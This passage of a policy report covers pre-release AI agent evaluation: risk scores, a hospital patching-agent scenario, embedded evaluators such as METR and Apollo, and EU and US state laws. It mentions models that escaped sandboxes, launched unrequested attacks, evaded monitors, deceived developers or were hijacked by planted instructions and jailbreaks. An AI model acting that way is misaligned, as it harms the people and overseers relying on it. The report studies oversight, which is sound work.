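The order of the levels is also debatable. MLCommons puts security near the top because an agent that leaks secrets or goes outside its task is unlikely to resist an attacker. That makes sense as the order in which to build benchmarks, but it is less useful to an operator, whose agent may face attackers from its first day, whatever level it has reached.

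### Turning the evidence into a score

AGENTSAFE, a governance framework for agents built on language models, condenses an agent's safety results into a "risk coverage score". Testers put the agent through 50 to 100 scenarios written for its job. They record how often its guardrails block planted instructions, how much attempted data theft its monitors detect, how often it acts on information it has made up, and how often attempts to stop it succeed, along with some other measures. The framework combines these into one number and allows more weight for severe and likely risks. As a weighted average, the score would be

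risk coverage score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each m is a test result, converted so that higher is safer, and each w is the weight of the risk it covers.

A single score makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent's guardrails block 98% of planted instructions and its monitors detect 95% of attempted thefts, but only 60% of attempts to stop it succeed. With equal weights, the score is about 84%, which looks acceptable even though the agent often can't be stopped.

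AGENTSAFE also suggests formal guarantees for stopping an agent. In its medical example, the system must halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. This target is admirably specific, but a bank of 100 scenarios cannot establish it, because supporting that level of reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For now, the framework offers a plan for validating its methods and leaves studies of large deployments to future work.

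Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a readiness index designed to stop good results from hiding bad ones. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four things: its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions, tools and other context (Q), its compliance with rules (C), and the operator's governance (G), such as whether someone owns the agent and can restore an earlier version. With equal weights,

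index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

The index is a geometric mean, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An agent needs 65 to be rated "ready with caveats" and 85 to be rated "ready". Some failures, including a critical safety failure or a breach involving tools, trigger a "hard block" that caps the index at 64. Missing evidence blocks release instead of counting as a pass.

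Bousetouane tried the index on twelve configurations, combining three language models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and two set-ups. One set-up had poor instructions and weak controls, and the other had much better ones. He calculated the index from 25 test turns per configuration, then gave each a separate exam of 10 turns. All six configurations rated as blocked failed the exam, and all three rated ready passed. Of the three rated ready with caveats, two failed, including one with an index of 80, the same as the one that passed. An operator who released every configuration above 65 would have released two that failed the exam.

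Bousetouane reports that the index ranks agents with an AUC of 0.98. This means that a randomly chosen passing configuration has a higher index than a randomly chosen failing one about 98% of the time, counting a tie as half. He reports an AUC of only 0.80 for behaviour scores alone, and concludes that evidence about context, compliance and governance improves the prediction.

His own table does not support that comparison. Every configuration that passed the exam had a behaviour score of at least 96, and every one that failed scored about 52 or less, so behaviour alone separates the two groups perfectly, for an AUC of 1. The experiment therefore does not show that governance evidence predicts failure better than a behavioural test. Such evidence may still be worth requiring, because a ten-turn exam cannot show what happens when an agent fails at night and nobody is responsible for it.

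The test's independence is also in question because Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software that calculates the index. The same software supplied the traps for both the index and the exam. A fair test would use agents that someone else built and failures that someone else recorded in real work.

In his larger test, of 10,000 turns, the mid-sized model failed on 49.79% of turns with the poor set-up and 0.54% with the better one. The strongest model did almost as badly with the poor set-up. The test turns were traps designed to cause failures, so these are not rates for ordinary work. But a difference this large suggests that an operator who relies on the developer's tests of the model, and never tests its own set-up, may be badly misled.

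### A patching agent at three levels of autonomy

Suppose a hospital group has 400 servers and installs about 800 patches a month. It is considering three ways to use an agent for this work. A read-only agent would list missing patches, a supervised agent would install each patch after a person approved it, and an unsupervised agent would install patches overnight and restart the servers itself. The marks in the table are illustrative, because only the hospital knows how much harm an hour without a given server would do.

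| Use | Main danger | Evidence before release | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent misses a serious flaw, or leaks a list of unpatched servers | It finds at least 95% of known gaps on 200 prepared servers | Its account can change anything |
| Supervised | A person approves a bad change without noticing | It chooses the right patches on copies of real servers, and approvers catch at least 19 of 20 planted mistakes | Approvers see only the agent's own summary |
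| Unsupervised | It disables many servers before anyone responds | About 3,000 varied trial installations with no harmful change | It can switch off its monitor or delete logs, or staff cannot restore a server in time |

The read-only agent could start soonest. If the hospital keeps its existing scanner running, it will be no worse off than before if the agent misses a patch. The hospital should still test whether an attacker could plant instructions in a software supplier's notices and get the agent to reveal which servers are vulnerable. On the MLCommons ladder, that is partly a security question for R4, even though the agent has the simplest of the three jobs.

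For supervised use, the hospital has to test its staff as well as the agent. At 800 patches a month, someone has to approve about 37 every working day, so there is a serious danger of automation bias, where approvers trust the agent's work without checking it properly. The hospital can measure this by planting mistakes in the patches and counting how many the approvers catch. If they miss half, the agent is in effect unsupervised, and the hospital should judge it by the stricter criteria for unsupervised use.

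Unsupervised use needs far more evidence. Even the 3,000 clean trials in the table could not rule out a harmful-change rate just under 0.1%. At 9,600 installations a year, this rate would mean roughly ten harmful changes. That could be acceptable for office machines that staff can restore in minutes, but not for a server that runs intensive care monitors. The hospital could therefore approve the agent for some servers and refuse it for others.

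Scoring formulas can help a hospital compare the three uses, but the scores depend heavily on how each factor is weighted. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes rating an agent from 1 to 3, with 3 the riskiest, on autonomy, reversibility, how far damage could spread ("blast radius") and how quickly the agent's own policy changes. A weighted average of 2.5 or more would make certain controls mandatory. If the unsupervised agent rates 3 for autonomy, 2 for reversibility, 3 for blast radius and 1 for policy change, it scores 2.25 with equal weights and avoids the mandatory controls. If the hospital instead gives policy change a weight of 10% and the others 30% each, the agent scores exactly 2.5 and needs them. Each institution chooses its own weights, so it could set them to avoid the controls.

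Counting an agent's tools can also make a less dangerous agent look riskier than a more dangerous one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each tool a weight, from 0.5 for one that only reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. If the hospital simply added these weights, a read-only agent with 40 data sources would get 20 points for its tools, while an unsupervised agent with three irreversible tools would get 15. *Recursive Governance* points out this flaw and instead uses a formula that limits how much the number of tools can affect the score.

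Bousetouane's index handles some of this better, but it still needs its hard blocks. Suppose the unsupervised agent scores 90 for behaviour, context and compliance, but only 30 for governance because nobody is on call at night. The geometric mean is about 68, which is enough for "ready with caveats". The hospital should still refuse it, because an agent that restarts servers overnight needs someone who can stop it, however well it scores on the other three measures.

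The hospital would also have to repeat much of this if it changed the model. Switching from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra would cut its bill and might improve the agent's work, but it would also put a model with Critical cyber ability on the hospital's network. Even though OpenAI decided to release that model, the hospital would still have to decide whether to give it a password for every server.

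### Fixed pass marks or a judgement on all the evidence

The main reason to fix pass marks in advance is that the people who decide on release are rarely neutral. By the time the results arrive, the developer has spent heavily on the model, and its competitors may be about to release theirs. Its senior staff may be sincere and still find reasons why a disappointing result doesn't matter. A pass mark they chose a year earlier is harder to explain away. Publishing the mark also lets outsiders check the decision, which they cannot do if the developer says only that it considered the evidence as a whole.

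A release threshold can be useful even if its exact value is partly arbitrary, as any limit on unrequested attacks would be. Such a limit would have forced OpenAI either to delay Astra or to explain publicly why the limit was wrong. Operators have the same problem on a smaller scale. A hospital manager who has promised savings from an agent will find a 93% result easy to accept unless someone wrote down a 95% minimum beforehand.

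Defenders of judgement can reply that a threshold is only as good as the test behind it. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. With a threshold of 40 hours, that scoring choice would have determined whether the model passed. Developers can also train a model until it meets a threshold without making it any safer.

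Pass marks also cover only the dangers their writers thought of. GPT-6.1 Astra strongly supports the case for judgement, because it was held back for failing to stay reliably within scope, a problem that a threshold for cyber ability would have missed. Decision-makers using judgement can also consider how protections work together. A somewhat disobedient model may be safe behind strong containment, while a better-behaved one may be dangerous with internet access. The safety cases that OpenAI hopes to develop for training suit this kind of reasoning.

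Fixed marks make it harder for a company to talk itself into a release, while judgement can catch a danger that nobody wrote down. A developer can get most of the benefit of both by blocking any release that misses a mark and using judgement to decide whether to release a system that meets them all. If the company decides that a mark is too strict, it can change it for the next model and publish its reasons before testing that model. If a test turns out to be broken, the developer should repair it and rerun it for the current model, after someone outside the release team has confirmed the fault.

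For Astra, this would have meant keeping the Critical definition and setting at least two thresholds before the tests began: the lowest acceptable refusal rate against jailbreaks and the highest acceptable rate of unrequested attacks in a given simulation. OpenAI might have chosen thresholds that Astra would have passed, but it would have had to choose them before knowing the results, which were 91.5% and 29.2% respectively.

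## Independent evaluators and their access

If a developer could repair a failed test only after an outside evaluator had confirmed the fault, the evaluator would need independence and access to the logs. An evaluator who hoped for the developer's next contract would have a reason to agree, and without the logs there would be no way to check.

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses what it tests, what it can see, how long it has, and whether it can publish without permission. Access matters as much as funding because, to find out the worst a model can do, an evaluator may need a version with the safeguards off, the model's unedited reasoning, and the developer's internal logs.

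The choice of tests can limit what outside evaluators find. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them in much the same way. An evaluator who only checks claims may never look into a danger the developer has made no claims about.

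Anthropic has published its conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need to be financially and operationally independent, have access that extends to how the company trained its models, and be free to publish. Anthropic also wants them to have enough expertise to notice when an evaluation has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned.

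Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is external but not fully independent financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so a damning report could cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee. Faculty's staff may still work honestly and skilfully, but a reader of a favourable report could not tell whether the model was safe or the evaluator had softened its findings. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

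### Government testers

Governments fund their own testers, so these testers do not depend on developers for income. They still depend on developers for access and time, because the agreements between them are voluntary.

The US centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has had one with OpenAI for longer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The centre got early access, learned how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Its staff then combined them with planted instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using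 and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

UK AISI had deeper access in the same period. OpenAI gave it models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and monitoring models whose reasoning it could read. The two teams met weekly, and TMCnet reports that the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. These success stories come from OpenAI, but the flaws were specific and the company fixed them, which is reasonable evidence that outsiders find flaws that staff miss.

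The institute had less success with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the repair, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. A developer could close this gap with a release criterion that lets whoever finds a serious flaw test the repaired version before customers can use it.

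### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

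That wording requires very little. CNBC notes that nobody has settled how companies should fund these outsiders, how much access they should have, or to whom they should report. The word "or" also matters, because an auditor normally checks a company against set criteria, while an evaluator could test one model for one danger.

Anthropic acted on its promise first. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. METR has the highest of three tiers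 of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table shows the main limits on each of these arrangements and on two of Anthropic's.

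| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
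| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by studying the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

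Apollo's assignment is the most clearly structured. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 person-days if they all work full time, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

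Apollo's access to OpenAI employees is not what Altman promised. Apollo can speak freely only with approved staff. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a concern would therefore have to trust OpenAI with it first. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

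Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An outsider who could search them might have connected what one OpenAI team noticed in May with the July incident. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These points are fair for a pilot, but there were also no standards when Altman made his promise.

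METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report: the misalignment section on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November. METR's October study with Redwood Research of OpenAI's monitors took two people three weeks.

### Proposed standards for outside evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most evaluators currently negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each developer. A developer can then favour whichever evaluator accepts the weakest terms.

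The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a minimum standard, called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose their measures, their elicitation methods and what counts as success or failure. These terms suit tests of models in internal use as well as tests before release, but they help only once a developer has agreed to a test.

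In its October proposal, METR calls for private interviews with company staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, evaluators would also have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels differ in what auditors do before release and in how much they learn about internal use.

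| Level | Before release | During internal deployment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with its reasoning visible and its filters removable | Rely mostly on the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Repeat some of the company's tests and check that it followed its release procedure | Interview staff and examine incident records and samples of logs | $1 million or more |
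| AAL-3, high | Review release decisions as the company makes them | Monitor models and computing use continuously, and read internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify the company's claims on the assumption that it may be lying | Use tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections to find hidden models | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They think AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027, if companies and funders invest enough, and AAL-4 late that year.

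The higher audit levels are meant to prevent "abstraction errors". For example, an auditor might examine a company's flagship product, correctly find it well controlled, and miss a riskier model that only staff use. OpenAI itself overlooked a version of its research model in July. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been completely accurate without revealing that the research model existed.

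METR's new position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It may exceed that level on payment, since AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay, and METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. But an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, whereas Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, though OpenAI's control over interviews fits that level poorly. Transluce's six weeks are more like AAL-1.

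A company can have a high level and still be unsafe, because an auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that its safeguards are terrible. The levels also don't set the pass marks missing from developers' frameworks, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted set of detailed criteria for these audits. Some of the paper's contributors also work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more business if companies adopted its proposals.

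### Secrets and accidents

Every outsider with access could leak a company's secrets. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable. METR limits its staff to approved devices and lets them see transcripts only from models they are authorised to use, according to METR (2026). It still had two notable security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

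Much of the danger goes away if evaluators work on the developer's computers and the secrets stay there. Companies planning a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", small groups who can see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Software may eventually let an evaluator run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one such system, though Brundage and colleagues note that it has worked only on small models outside production.

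An outside reviewer who can read the full report and has no reason to hide the redacted passages gives the public some protection against redactions that merely suit the developer. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and judged, among other things, whether the reasons for the redactions were sound. In an earlier review, METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and interviewed key employees.

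This does not help when a developer withholds the information from the evaluator too. METR once judged an OpenAI model to be low-risk partly because OpenAI had not made relevant changes to its architecture. To make the same argument about a Claude model today, METR would probably have to take Anthropic's word that it had made no such changes. At a minimum, an evaluator in that position should state which of its conclusions depend on the developer's unverified claims.

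Outside testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries at two outside testing partners. Testers should therefore meet the same containment criteria as developers. Embedding evaluators with the developer may also help, because risky tests can then run in one well-guarded environment instead of several weaker ones. However, any faults in the developer's sandbox would then affect the evaluators' tests, so someone independent should test the sandbox first.

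### Too few people

Anthropic granted six people from METR employee-level access to assess AI risks, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disagreed in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

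The Hugging Face investigation supports his worry. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that their AI agents' analysis was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. More computing power would have let the team run more agents, but it would not have helped the team check the agents' work.

Independent evaluation is probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about 70 times the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit, although it has many other projects to fund. Many of the people with the necessary skills hold shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees work on narrow technical parts of an audit if a long waiting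 period would leave too few experts.

A small team of AI evaluators can still do useful work by examining samples, as financial auditors do, provided the evaluators pick the sample and report how much they left out. Brundage and colleagues would also match the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, respond to each major release or incident, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitors. This is manageable for a few developers, but not yet for every model they build.

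Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology if they did all the auditing themselves. They would rather have private auditors do most of the work while public bodies accredit them and punish negligence, as in financial auditing. Their caution about relying on governments seems right for audits of a whole company that require extensive access, but it is less convincing for cyber and biological testing, where UK AISI has repeatedly found serious problems.

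### Dependence on the developer

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to share unflattering information with evaluators, which would make a formal right to interview them less useful.

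The usual way to keep an evaluator from depending financially on one client is to fund it from many sources, but this is difficult in a small industry. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An evaluator paid equally by the six signatories of the White House accord, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, a higher limit, or a common fund that separates payment from the choice of evaluator.

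Publication rights help more directly. Because OpenAI and its assessors published many of their terms, critics could compare those terms with Altman's promise within a day. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a company will not produce its records. In a release decision, this would mean treating claims that nobody could check as unproven.

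The developer can still decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator that loses access can publish what it already knows but cannot test the next model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Either measure would give a developer a commercial reason to keep an evaluator it dislikes, but neither would apply to models the developer never sells. Only a legal duty could guarantee outside evaluators access to those models.

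## Legal duties before release

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says this is the first such rule in the United States. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but they might never test a model themselves. Other recent laws have similar limits. They make a developer's rules enforceable and require reports of very serious incidents, but mostly let the developer decide whether a dangerous test should go ahead.

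### The EU AI Act

The AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models mainly to the point when a provider (the Act's term for a developer) places a model on the market, meaning that it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's escape from a sandbox probably wouldn't count as such testing, because it isn't a planned trial.

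Some duties still require action before release. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can arise during training. Under Article 55, the provider must also evaluate the model, secure it, reduce systemic risks (including those from its development) and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. To comply on the day of release, a provider has to do much of this work earlier.

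The Act is less clear about models that stay inside the company. Under recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that runs part of a commercial service could therefore fall under the Act. The Act probably would not cover the research model that OpenAI tested alongside GPT-5.6 Sol in July and never meant to release. It would then cover only Sol, although both models were behind the same attack.

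The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of training. They complete a full assessment before release and send the AI Office a report on the model. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can demonstrate compliance in another way.

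Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the provider to withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced any fines yet. The limits of the testing exclusion will remain uncertain until the Commission or a court applies it to a case.

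### California's SB 53

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers disclose their assessments directly to regulators under the AI Act, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish a good deal of information. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, provides the text of the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

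A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased models. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. The developer must then follow the framework, so if OpenAI's framework included its rule that a model must pass an alignment check before staff can use it, breaking that rule would be illegal.

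SB 53 does not set pass marks, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and the law would not have prevented this as long as the company explained the change.

The provisions on internal use are the most relevant to testing. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. They give the office some information about models that nobody outside the company can buy. But the office sees only summaries of the developer's own assessments, and the law does not define "internal use". A developer could argue that a hacking test is evaluation rather than use,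 and leave it out.

When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as release. SecureBio could therefore test a version that did not refuse requests months before the developer had to publish anything.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is much narrower than that of a control incident in the federal practices. It covers:

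- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

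The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not list outside evaluators, so it might be of little help to the researchers who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communications with evaluators, although California also has broader whistleblower laws.

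Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53, but Pozza, Scott and White note that it gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident. Developers report to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can share the information with other authorities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The reporting form will include a question about whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI.

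The new office inside the department could matter more than the deadline. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* reports that the office can make rules, such as requiring follow-up reports after an incident or requiring developers to submit their frameworks. New York could therefore ask for more information about testing without passing another statute, within any limits the law places on that power.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the broadest trigger. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The requirement covers training and testing, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and includes nothing about the risks of a test. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

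The framework and audit requirements are more substantial, and both start in 2028. Auditors will get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

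Because the framework has to cover internal use, an Illinois auditor could examine whether a developer followed its own rules for an unreleased model. But a developer with weak rules could comply with them fully. Audits are also yearly, so an auditor might not learn about a dangerous test until many months later.

| Law | What triggers duties | Evaluation it requires | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
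|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Crossing the computing threshold, placing a model on the market, a serious incident | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Starting to train, internal use, release, a critical safety incident | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | The public gets summaries; the state gets reports on internal use and incidents | $1 million per violation |
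| RAISE Act | Release, a critical safety incident | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | The Department of Financial Services gets incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 | Developing or operating a model in Illinois, internal use, release, a critical safety incident | Whatever the framework specifies, with a yearly audit of compliance | The public, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

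### California's rules for auditors

California approved two further laws on 9 September 2026 that concern auditors. SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Such an organisation would have to show expertise in assessing AI risks and remain free of the assessed company's control. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The criteria refer to systems "in operation", which may not include a model under test.

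AB 1405 will require the agency to set up a public registry by 2029 and then bar unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have prohibited them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The weaker rule makes it easier to find auditors in a small field, but it gives auditors who hope to work for the company later a reason to be lenient.

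### Federal action

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, with a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and a threat to withhold some broadband funding. The orders have not repealed any of the five state laws discussed here. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission, which has proposed a policy statement on the subject, has the authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

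In May, the administration was considering whether to require government clearance for some models before release. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that a senior White House adviser compared the idea to drug approval. Clearance would be much stronger than the early look at new models that Trump has since ordered, because officials could refuse to clear a model. But depending on how the government wrote the rule, the requirement might still apply too late to cover testing and internal use.

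The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require companies that train the most capable models to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A draft from June gives an idea of how strict such a law could be. Auditors would have visited every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, and penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The centre now called CAISSI would have certified the auditors (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

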